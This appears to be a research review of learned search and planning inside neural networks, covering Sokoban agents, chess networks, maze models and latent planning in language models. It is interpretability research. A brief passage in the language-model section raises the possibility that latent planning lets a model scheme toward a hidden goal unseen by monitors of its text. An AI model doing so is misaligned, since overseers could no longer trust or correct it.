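Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the standard test set. What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, so they guessed that the network would plan square by square. They gave every square two labels.

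- **Player's path:** whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, the direction of that step.
- **Box paths:** whether the player will push a box off the square and, if so, which way the next one will go.

Each label is "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". The labels depend on what the network does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after it finished a level.

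They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from activations. The smallest probe used only the 32 activations that one layer stored for the square being labeled, and had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. They also trained baseline probes of the same kind on the board instead of the network's activations. If the baselines had done equally well, the probes' success would not have been evidence about the network.

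The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, calculated for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the label "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. One box probe had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920 for this label, which gives an F1 of 0.91. The results below are F1 scores averaged over all five labels, with the network's activations taken from its second layer.

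| What the probe uses | Player's path | Box paths |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The larger patch helped the baselines a lot but hardly helped the probes that used activations. This suggests that the network stores its information about a square at the matching position in its own grid. The researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap or mistake.

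The same method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. To test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the network's action one to ten steps later. These probes had 64 times as many adjustable values as the small ones but only slightly outperformed their baselines. The plan is apparently more like a map with arrows than a list of moves.

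This is good evidence for the first condition, but the network might have produced the arrows in a single pass, using heuristics that are usually right. The second condition depends more on how the network produced the arrows.

### Watching the plan change

To look for evaluation, Bush and colleagues read out the plan after every tick or every move to see how it changed. In one level, the plan first routed a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player from reaching another box and target. The plan later changed to a longer route that kept the corridor open. In other levels, the plan initially routed two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them to a different target.

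The researchers also changed levels while the network was playing. When they built a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. In levels with no player, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although nothing could push the boxes. In some of these levels, the completed plan later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

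Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, as in bidirectional search, and several grew at the same time. Over 15 extra ticks at the start of each of 1,000 levels, the plans also became more accurate predictions of what the network later did.

Another set of levels tested whether the network uses the extra time to extend routes. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the network discovers this by working backward from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps for corridors two squares long, two steps for corridors of ten squares, and three for corridors of 14.

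The evidence is weaker for evaluation than for the other two conditions. Much of it consists of selected examples in handmade levels, and the network can change a plan without evaluating it. The corridor results show that information from the far end takes time to reach the entrance, but a process that spreads information across the board without comparing options could produce the same delay. Bush and colleagues describe their evidence on how plans form as qualitative, and rely on interventions for firmer conclusions.

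### Changing the plan from outside

For each label, a linear probe has a direction, which is a list of 32 numbers. The more closely the activations at a square match that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts the label. Adding the direction for "right" to the activations at a square should therefore put a "right" arrow in the plan at that square. If the network uses the plan to choose its moves, the moves should change too.

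Bush and colleagues tested this in 200 levels where the player had a short and a long route to the boxes, and in another 200 where one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the direction for "never" at the squares of the short route and the direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

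| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly, so the result for boxes in the first layer is not very strong. The other results clearly support the third condition.

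Interventions could also improve the network's play. Another 200 levels had a corridor that the network always blocked unless it had extra time to compute. Adding the correct arrow near the entrance, like giving the network extra time, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The network began to benefit from extra time in the same period of training when the arrows became easy to read.

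Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on their own DRC in 2024. When they used a probe to redirect a box, the network followed the new direction 43.7% of the time on average. Some of the failures occurred because the intervention could not make the network carry out pushes that would have made the level impossible. They considered it proven that the network has a plan and acts on it, but found "very little evidence" of search. They had not found several plans in the activations at once, or any record of how good each plan was.

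### The algorithm in the weights

A year later, the same group did find competing routes and something like a rating for each. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 of the network's channels by hand, then traced how its weights connect them. They presented the work at a conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The researchers could read the plan directly from certain channels without training a probe. In a box-down channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will move down. Fifty-nine channels carry parts of the plan, and the researchers call them path channels. Of these, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the player's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The network's other 37 channels include some that mark the targets, some that hold only the next action, and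 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term path channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

The plan develops in five stages, which overlap in practice.

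1. **Starting.** The first weights to process the board recognize boxes, targets and the player, and put small pieces of path next to them.
2. **Extending.** Other weights copy each piece onto the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Going straight is strongly weighted and turning is weighted less, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.
3. **Pruning.** A path that runs into a wall receives a negative activation there. The weights that extended the path now pass this negative value back along it, and the path fades.
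4. **Choosing.** Where paths in different directions compete for the same square, each one weakens the others, and the strongest survives. This is a winner-takes-all mechanism.
5. **Acting.** The player's channels copy the box paths and add a route to the box. Further channels then pick out the arrow at the player's own square, and this becomes the next move.

The choosing stage can turn a small lead into a clear decision. In a simplified version, each direction's strength falls by half of the other's at every update. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they fall to 0.35 and 0.20, then to 0.25 and 0.025. After one more update, "right" is negative and "down" is still about 0.24. In the real network, each direction also reinforces itself.

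Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths remained.

Pruning provides better evidence of evaluation than anything in the earlier papers. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued straight, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value from the wall then travelled back to the junction, where the path took the other branch and met the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network kept its first path and planned to push the box through the wall.

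They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making the activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers say the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, including choosing between directions.

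#### How much of the network this explains

To measure how much the network relies on its path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the memory in them by replacing their activations with those the network would have had if it had seen only the previous position. This leaves short calculations intact but erases anything built up over a longer time.

| Channels without memory | Fall in the share of levels solved |
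|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle and last rows can be compared fairly because they involve equal numbers of channels, and the path channels still mattered about four times as much as the others. The 10.5% also shows that the other channels retain something useful, so the network's memory holds more than the plan.

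The researchers then compared two ways of redirecting the network, by changing the channels they had labelled or by using the directions from their earlier probes. An attempt counted as a success if it changed at least one of the network's actions.

| What they changed | Labelled channels | Probe directions |
|---|---|---|
| Box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Player's movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

They conclude that the probes had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. But the difference for boxes is under four percentage points and within the margin of error, so the conclusion rests mainly on the results for the player's movements. The player's scores are lower partly because its channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that pushed one.

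Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network had trained only on small boards, and it failed on a zigzag level on boards larger than 15 by 15 because activations in the path channels faded as a path grew longer, so the two ends never met. The researchers made the weights that maintain the paths 20% larger, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25. A larger increase made the plans chaotic on very large boards. The successful fix makes the researchers' explanation of the network more convincing than if it had only fit past observations.

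Four other training runs with different random starting weights produced the same main parts: short-term and long-term path channels, weights that extend paths, and competition between directions. The researchers labeled these networks with a simpler automatic method, and the competition was clear in most but not all of them. In the original run, the competition appeared within the first 1% of training.

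The researchers do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. The detailed account covers only one type of network and one game, and Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious starting points. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a different design and preliminary evidence in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

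### Is it an internal optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist" and that this network is one. They use the word "agentic" to distinguish the network from transformers that fit lines by gradient descent, because those transformers also optimize but do not act. The 2019 definition requires a system to search internally through a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

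The search is clearly internal. The weights are fixed, no outside program helps, and the plan forms while the network is playing.

It is less obvious whether the network searches through a space of possibilities. It represents alternative routes at the same time, drops those that fail and selects from the rest, which is roughly the evidence of search that Garriga-Alonso had asked for in 2023. But it compares directions one square at a time, whereas a chess program lists complete plans and scores each one. It also handles each box separately instead of representing the whole position that a plan would lead to. NicholasKees and janus had predicted that learned search might look unfamiliar in ways like this. Someone who thinks search requires comparing whole plans could still deny that the network is searching.

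The weights also change the earlier dispute about extra thinking time. In the additional ticks, the network computes longer paths and removes dead ends. A sceptic could still say that it is only calculating more features of the board, since these paths are features. But whether to call this a repeated heuristic or search now depends on what those terms mean, not on any unknown fact about the mechanism.

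#### Path activations as an objective

An explicit objective is the hardest requirement to meet. The researchers propose the strength of the path activations as a candidate, comparing it to a value function, which estimates how good each action is. Targets strengthen paths, walls weaken them, and the strongest path determines the move. When the researchers changed these activations, the network's choices changed.

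One difficulty is that path strength doesn't reflect a path's length. Each step in training reduced the network's reward by 0.1, so a longer path should get a lower value. The network still normally takes short routes because all paths grow at about the same speed, and the shorter one connects first.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by giving the network two unfinished paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore chose based on which path connected first and how strongly, not on the number of steps.

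This alone doesn't disqualify the network as an optimizer. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding the shortest route, doesn't need to compare lengths either. It explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, so the first route it finds is the shortest. It is still search, and its objective is just a test of whether it has reached the goal.

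Such a test is harder to locate in the Sokoban network. The network clearly represents where the targets are, and it can make plans for new layouts and for levels with five or six boxes instead of four. But the rule that boxes belong on targets is spread across the weights that start paths at targets, extend them and stop them. The same activation both marks a route and rates it, so the network has no separate part that could rate an arbitrary plan the way a chess program's evaluation function can rate any position. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe what they found more cautiously as "sort of a value function" in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, but still conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

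The network has another component that estimates value, because its training method required it to predict its future reward. This prediction reflects the number of steps remaining, but the researchers think it is probably calculated by counting the active squares in the path channels after the plan exists. In 2024, they looked for signs that the prediction contained separate values for competing plans and found none. The prediction therefore seems to describe the chosen plan without helping to choose it.

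Even if path strength is an objective, the fact that the network ignores the step penalty does not prove its goal differs from the one it was trained on. A chess program with an inaccurate evaluation function still has winning as its goal. Similarly, the network might be pursuing the training reward with a rough method that nearly always finds short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues instead treat the neglect of the penalty as a real but harmless difference between the learned values and the reward. The two-path experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it started the network from activations it would not normally reach.

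A strict reading of the definition may exclude very little, as an earlier maze network shows. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on work at the research organization FAR AI that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network that repeatedly fills in dead ends until only the path between two points remains. The note calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but not a useful model of more capable optimizers because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network does much more, weighing competing routes and abandoning bad ones, but its goals are also limited to connecting one kind of object with another.

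The target swap that NicholasKees and janus suggested could show how separable the network's objective is. Researchers would change only the weights that detect targets, so that they responded to some other kind of square. The interventions so far have changed which route a box takes, but not which kind of square the network treats as a destination.

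## Look-ahead and goal representations in chess and maze networks

Researchers could watch routes compete in the Sokoban network. Finding a single future move inside a network is weaker evidence of search, because look-ahead only means representing future moves or states and using them to choose the present action, whereas search also involves comparing alternatives. A chess player who sees that a knight sacrifice leads to checkmate has looked ahead, even without considering any other move. If the sacrifice didn't work, the player could make a safe-looking move out of habit, still without comparing two lines of play.

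Much of the research on look-ahead concerns Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes each position once and gives every legal move a probability, yet its Lichess rating is above 2,600. Among the five hard cases, it most resembles the grandmaster with one second.

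We can't tell from the network's training whether it searches, because a network can copy the results of a search without searching, as the chess table shows. This network learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes similar training for a newer Leela network, which learned to predict how often a tree search had visited each move.

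### A future move in the activations

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can ask which squares matter for a decision. In one puzzle, white moves a knight to g6 (turn 1), black has to capture it with a pawn (turn 2), and white moves a rook to h4 for checkmate (turn 3).

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, since they would not have known which future moves to look for. About 22,500 remained. This filtering makes look-ahead easier to find, but the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the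 first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move:

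log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the piece lands on turn 3 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing squares of turns 1 and 3, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. In the example, information stored at h4 therefore affects whether the network moves its knight to g6, although the rook has not yet moved there.

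One of the network's 360 attention heads, L12H12, often carries this information from the landing square of turn 3 to the landing square of turn 1. A head has 4,096 attention values, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the one value that connects these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 values together.

Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If a rook will move on turn 3, the rook heads could help work out what it can do from its new square. Jenner and colleagues tested this in puzzles with longer solutions by stopping the relevant heads from carrying information away from that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe also predicted the move on turn 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with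 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its present one. Jenner and colleagues call them an existence proof of complex algorithms in a network that was not trained to demonstrate them. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes does, but considers the work only mildly useful for AI safety. The usual worry about internal optimizers involves a general search with a compact, replaceable objective. The team did not look for such an objective in Leela, and Jenner thinks it is unlikely to have one. Any search it performs probably relies on many chess-specific heuristics and may not explicitly represent the goal of winning.

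### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to turns 5 and 7. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, but even for turn 7 they did better than probes on a random network. The effect of patching depended heavily on the type of puzzle. For turn 5, it was large when each of the opponent's replies landed on the square the player had just moved to, and very small when the player's own move on turn 5 landed where the opponent had just moved.

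L12H12 also carried information back from turn 5 and responded to similar patterns of landing squares whether they came early or late in a line. It was more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in longer puzzles that did not. Cruz takes the repeated patterns as a sign of a general mechanism but acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

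Cruz also looked at 609 positions with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Suppose one line starts with a knight move and the other with a queen move that prepares a bishop move. In positions like this, patching the bishop's landing square often made the network more likely to choose the knight move. The network therefore represents parts of at least two lines, and both affect its choice.

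Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that Leela compares candidates, but there is a simpler explanation. The moves' probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If two moves have equal scores and one score falls by 1, their probabilities change from 50% each to 27% and 73%. The network could be scoring each move separately and comparing the scores only at the output, as an image classifier does with labels. Cruz found that L12H12 seemed to carry information within each line but not between lines. Leela still differs from a classifier because its scores depend partly on later moves.

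*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence of separate calculations in BT4, a newer Leela network. Without tree search, BT4 solves 97% of mate-in-two puzzles and 71% of mate-in-five puzzles. The researchers trained simpler components to imitate its layers and split their activations into features, many with a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability.

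On average, only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both, though chance would give 0.17%. When the network clearly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.6%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but features for the other move by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. These results suggest that the candidates have little influence on each other before the output, although a few important connections could exist despite the low average. The network's design may also encourage this separation, because it computes each move's score only from the final activations at the squares where the move starts and ends.

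The calculations can still share information. In one position, white could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture at 36%. When the researchers removed a feature that detects white's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91%. The queen move's score rose and the scores of its two main rivals fell, so the change did not come only from probabilities having to add up to 100%. The feature therefore affects several moves, but this does not mean that BT4 compares them with each other.

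None of these studies shows Leela evaluating two lines of play, comparing them, and using the result before the output. But in the Sokoban network, competing paths weakened each other while the plan was still forming. Whether Leela searches therefore depends partly on whether scoring candidates separately and choosing the highest score counts as search.

### How the choice changes across layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They adapted the logit lens to read out the network's preferred moves after each layer, as if the later layers added nothing. They played the resulting versions of the network against each other to measure their strength.

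| Moves read out after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| The full network | 2,268 |

Until the late layers, the network's ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with its final ranking. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. This looks a little like the cycle of proposing and refining that NicholasKees and janus expected in transformers, but it could also be a series of increasingly complex heuristics, which is how Sandmann and colleagues describe the intermediate preferences.

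The network sometimes solved a puzzle in an intermediate layer but output a wrong move. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", along with 23,601 that the network solved. The network still seemed to look ahead in forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the move on turn 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and the connection in L12H12 still affected the probability of the correct move. In 68% of forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

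To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations after layer 13 so that the network placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

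With steering, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles often involve sacrifices, so a more aggressive network might solve more of them even if it had not previously found the solutions. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety makes the network less likely to choose the correct moves, but weaker evidence that steering only removes whatever overrides them.

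The training objective did not require this caution. When the researchers ran the type of tree search that Leela learned to imitate, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move in forgotten puzzles. The network also has an output that estimates who will win. Given the position after each move, this output rated the correct move above the network's choice in 97% of forgotten puzzles. The network can therefore evaluate the resulting positions better than its choice of move suggests.

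Leela's final choice of move depends partly on preferences that can override the best line its look-ahead mechanism has found. This makes it harder to identify an objective for Leela, because finding the mechanism does not tell us how much it controls the choice.

### Cheese and the top-right corner

The cheese-seeking network's possible goals are easier to study because they have visible locations. Langosco and colleagues trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

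In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and another location, three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. A planner that only sought a short route would not use straight-line distance when walls were in the way.

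Mini and colleagues then measured how well they could redirect the mouse by editing the eleven channels that track the cheese. For each target square, they calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to it. A path with two steps of probability 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one activation in one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The mouse was harder to redirect to squares farther from its usual path to the top-right corner.

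In an earlier post, Mini and colleagues called the single edit "locally retargeting the search". However, the experiments did not test whether the network searches, and the edit did not clearly replace its objective. The channels may only record where the cheese is. Editing them would then change the cheese's location as the network represents it, and the mouse would still be looking for cheese. The target swap that NicholasKees and janus suggested would instead make the mouse look for a different kind of object.

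The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They calculated a similar vector for the top-right corner by changing how far up the maze extended there. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects occurred.

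If the network stored its current goal in a single place, adding and subtracting a vector should have opposite effects. The results fit better with cheese being one of several influences on the mouse's moves. Mini and colleagues likewise conclude that the network has multiple goals that depend on the situation. This is a problem for a test based on the 2019 definition, because a researcher who stopped after finding the cheese channels would miss the attraction to the corner.

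### Transformers that solve mazes

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* sets out another group's plan to train small language-model-style transformers on shortest paths through mazes, specifically to study how they search internally. It describes search as a process that might explore several sequences of actions in parallel and evaluate which is best. Mazes suit this purpose because researchers already understand the algorithms for solving them, so they would know what to look for.

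*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results. The transformer receives each maze as text that lists the connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target, and outputs a path one square at a time. The results below are for the better of two models, tested on mazes that were not in its training data. The dense mazes it was trained on were no larger than 6 × 6.

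| Result | 6 × 6 mazes | 7 × 7 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Path reaches the target | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Path never goes through a wall | 84.0% | 29.7% |
| Path is exactly correct | 82.4% | 29.3% |

The model nearly always ended at the target, but in the larger mazes it usually got there by going through walls, which a standard route-finding algorithm would never do. Reaching the target may not show that the model was heading for it. Every path in training ended with the target square, so the model could have learned to write that square last, whatever came before it.

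Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an internal map of the maze. Linear probes could reconstruct most of the walls from the activations at a single token, just before the path begins, and were most accurate at an early layer. The map became clearer during training at about the same time as the better model's performance improved, which the researchers call suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the map. In the other, smaller model, they also found an attention head that focuses on squares one step away from the current position, which could help it choose a legal next move.

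*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) provided stronger evidence from two new models, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The researchers analyzed the models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features represented a connection between two particular squares. Switching such a feature on or off could change the model's path as if the maze had changed. Switching features on worked better than switching them off.

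One of the models used two features for each connection, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit the map with a single probe direction failed. The models could also handle some mazes with more connections than those in training if the researchers added the extra connections by switching on features. They failed when the same connections appeared in the text, which made the input longer than usual. This suggests that the models had more trouble processing a long description than using the resulting map.

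These experiments show that the models use a map of the maze, but not how they turn it into a route. A model could compare several routes, follow one route backward from the target, or use a heuristic to choose each square. Neither study found alternative routes, or ratings of those routes, in the activations, so the group's original question about how these models search remains unanswered.

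## Latent planning in language models

Latent planning takes place in a language model's activations and does not appear in its text. In chess and mazes, researchers know what a future step looks like, but a language model's next steps could be almost any words. Researchers have therefore looked for latent planning in rhyming couplets, where a reader can predict from the first line what sound will end the second. Couplets also call for planning, because a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits.

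Latent planning matters for safety because people can read a model's text much more easily than its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that latent planning could let a model scheme, meaning pursue a hidden goal, without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

### From readable words to planned words

Early studies tested only whether future text could be decoded from a model's activations. Pal and colleagues recovered upcoming tokens this way in 2023, but did not call it planning. In 2025, Dong and colleagues asked models for stories and trained probes to predict features of each story from the activations on the request. They treated successful prediction as evidence of planning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses a similar criterion and reports that activations in two models predict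 the items the models are about to generate, though much less well for items further ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that this criterion is too loose. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of the later numbers, but continuing the series takes no planning. Probes can also find information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a representation of a later word or concept to have two effects.

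- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, and not simply as the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. There is no backward planning, because the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital, so the model does not choose it to prepare for "Austin".

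Of the five hard cases, the thermostat, the image classifier and the chess table don't do latent planning, because none of them represents a later output. The chess program does when it gives up a piece because it has found the checkmate that follows, and so does a grandmaster who spots the same combination in one second. Latent planning, like look-ahead, can occur without search, because neither condition requires comparing alternatives.

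### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model using a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's layers with about 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

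According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with words such as "habit" much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase "like a" leads naturally to an animal but not to a habit, so this example meets both conditions. When the researchers inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model ended the line with "green".

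*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the "green" intervention on the carrot poem worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. They did not report how strong their interventions were, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

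### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a simpler case of planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which most people would complete with "an accountant". To choose "an", the model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. In a similar task, the model had to write "is" or "are" before giving the number of dogs that remained.

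All the models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a", even when "an" was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did progressively better on the "an" cases, and the largest got more than 80% of them right. The smaller models sometimes chose the wrong word even when they could work out the answer. In the dog task, they could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

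Transcoders revealed features for words such as "accountant", which activated other features that favoured "an". Removing the "accountant" features in cases the model had got right made it choose "an" less often. Strengthening them fivefold in cases it had got wrong made it choose "an" much more often, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help. Removing or strengthening the "accountant" features had little effect in cases that called for "a", presumably because "a" is the default and a plan is needed only to override it.

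The "accountant" feature might make "an" more likely by association, without any intermediate steps. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the feature while holding the model's other features fixed. This hurt as often as it helped, so most of the feature's effect must pass through other features. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for a phrase like "there is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of planning.

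These results satisfy both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word beyond the next. Couplets require a longer reach.

### Couplets without much backward planning

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines written by a language model, so that the models they tested could not recall a poem from their training data. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme.

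The larger models mostly used a procedure with little planning. The rhyme had little influence on how they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the models attend back to the last word of the first line, copy its sound, and choose a word to match.

To test for forward planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, a reasonable rate given that they produced an ordinary rhyme only 60% of the time.

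A test for backward planning used the second lines that the model had written with and without this steering, minus the last word of each. The steered model then completed both sets. If the lines written with steering had set up the new rhyme, the model should have been better at ending them with that rhyme, but it did about equally well with both sets.

In a second comparison, without steering, the models supplied the original rhyme nearly every time after their original lines, but only about 60% of the time after the steered lines. This difference is weaker evidence of backward planning than it appears, because the researchers had selected couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly, which inflates the first figure. They conclude that the models lack strong backward planning for couplets, although the results for the two largest models are slight evidence for it.

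The researchers did find some shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features while models continued simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes built a whole phrase around the corresponding word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with common cases, such as choosing between "a" and "an", where it most reduces training error. Ordinary training may also give models little incentive to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still predicts the next word from the original text, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Reinforcement learning may create more incentive to plan, because the model continues from its own output.

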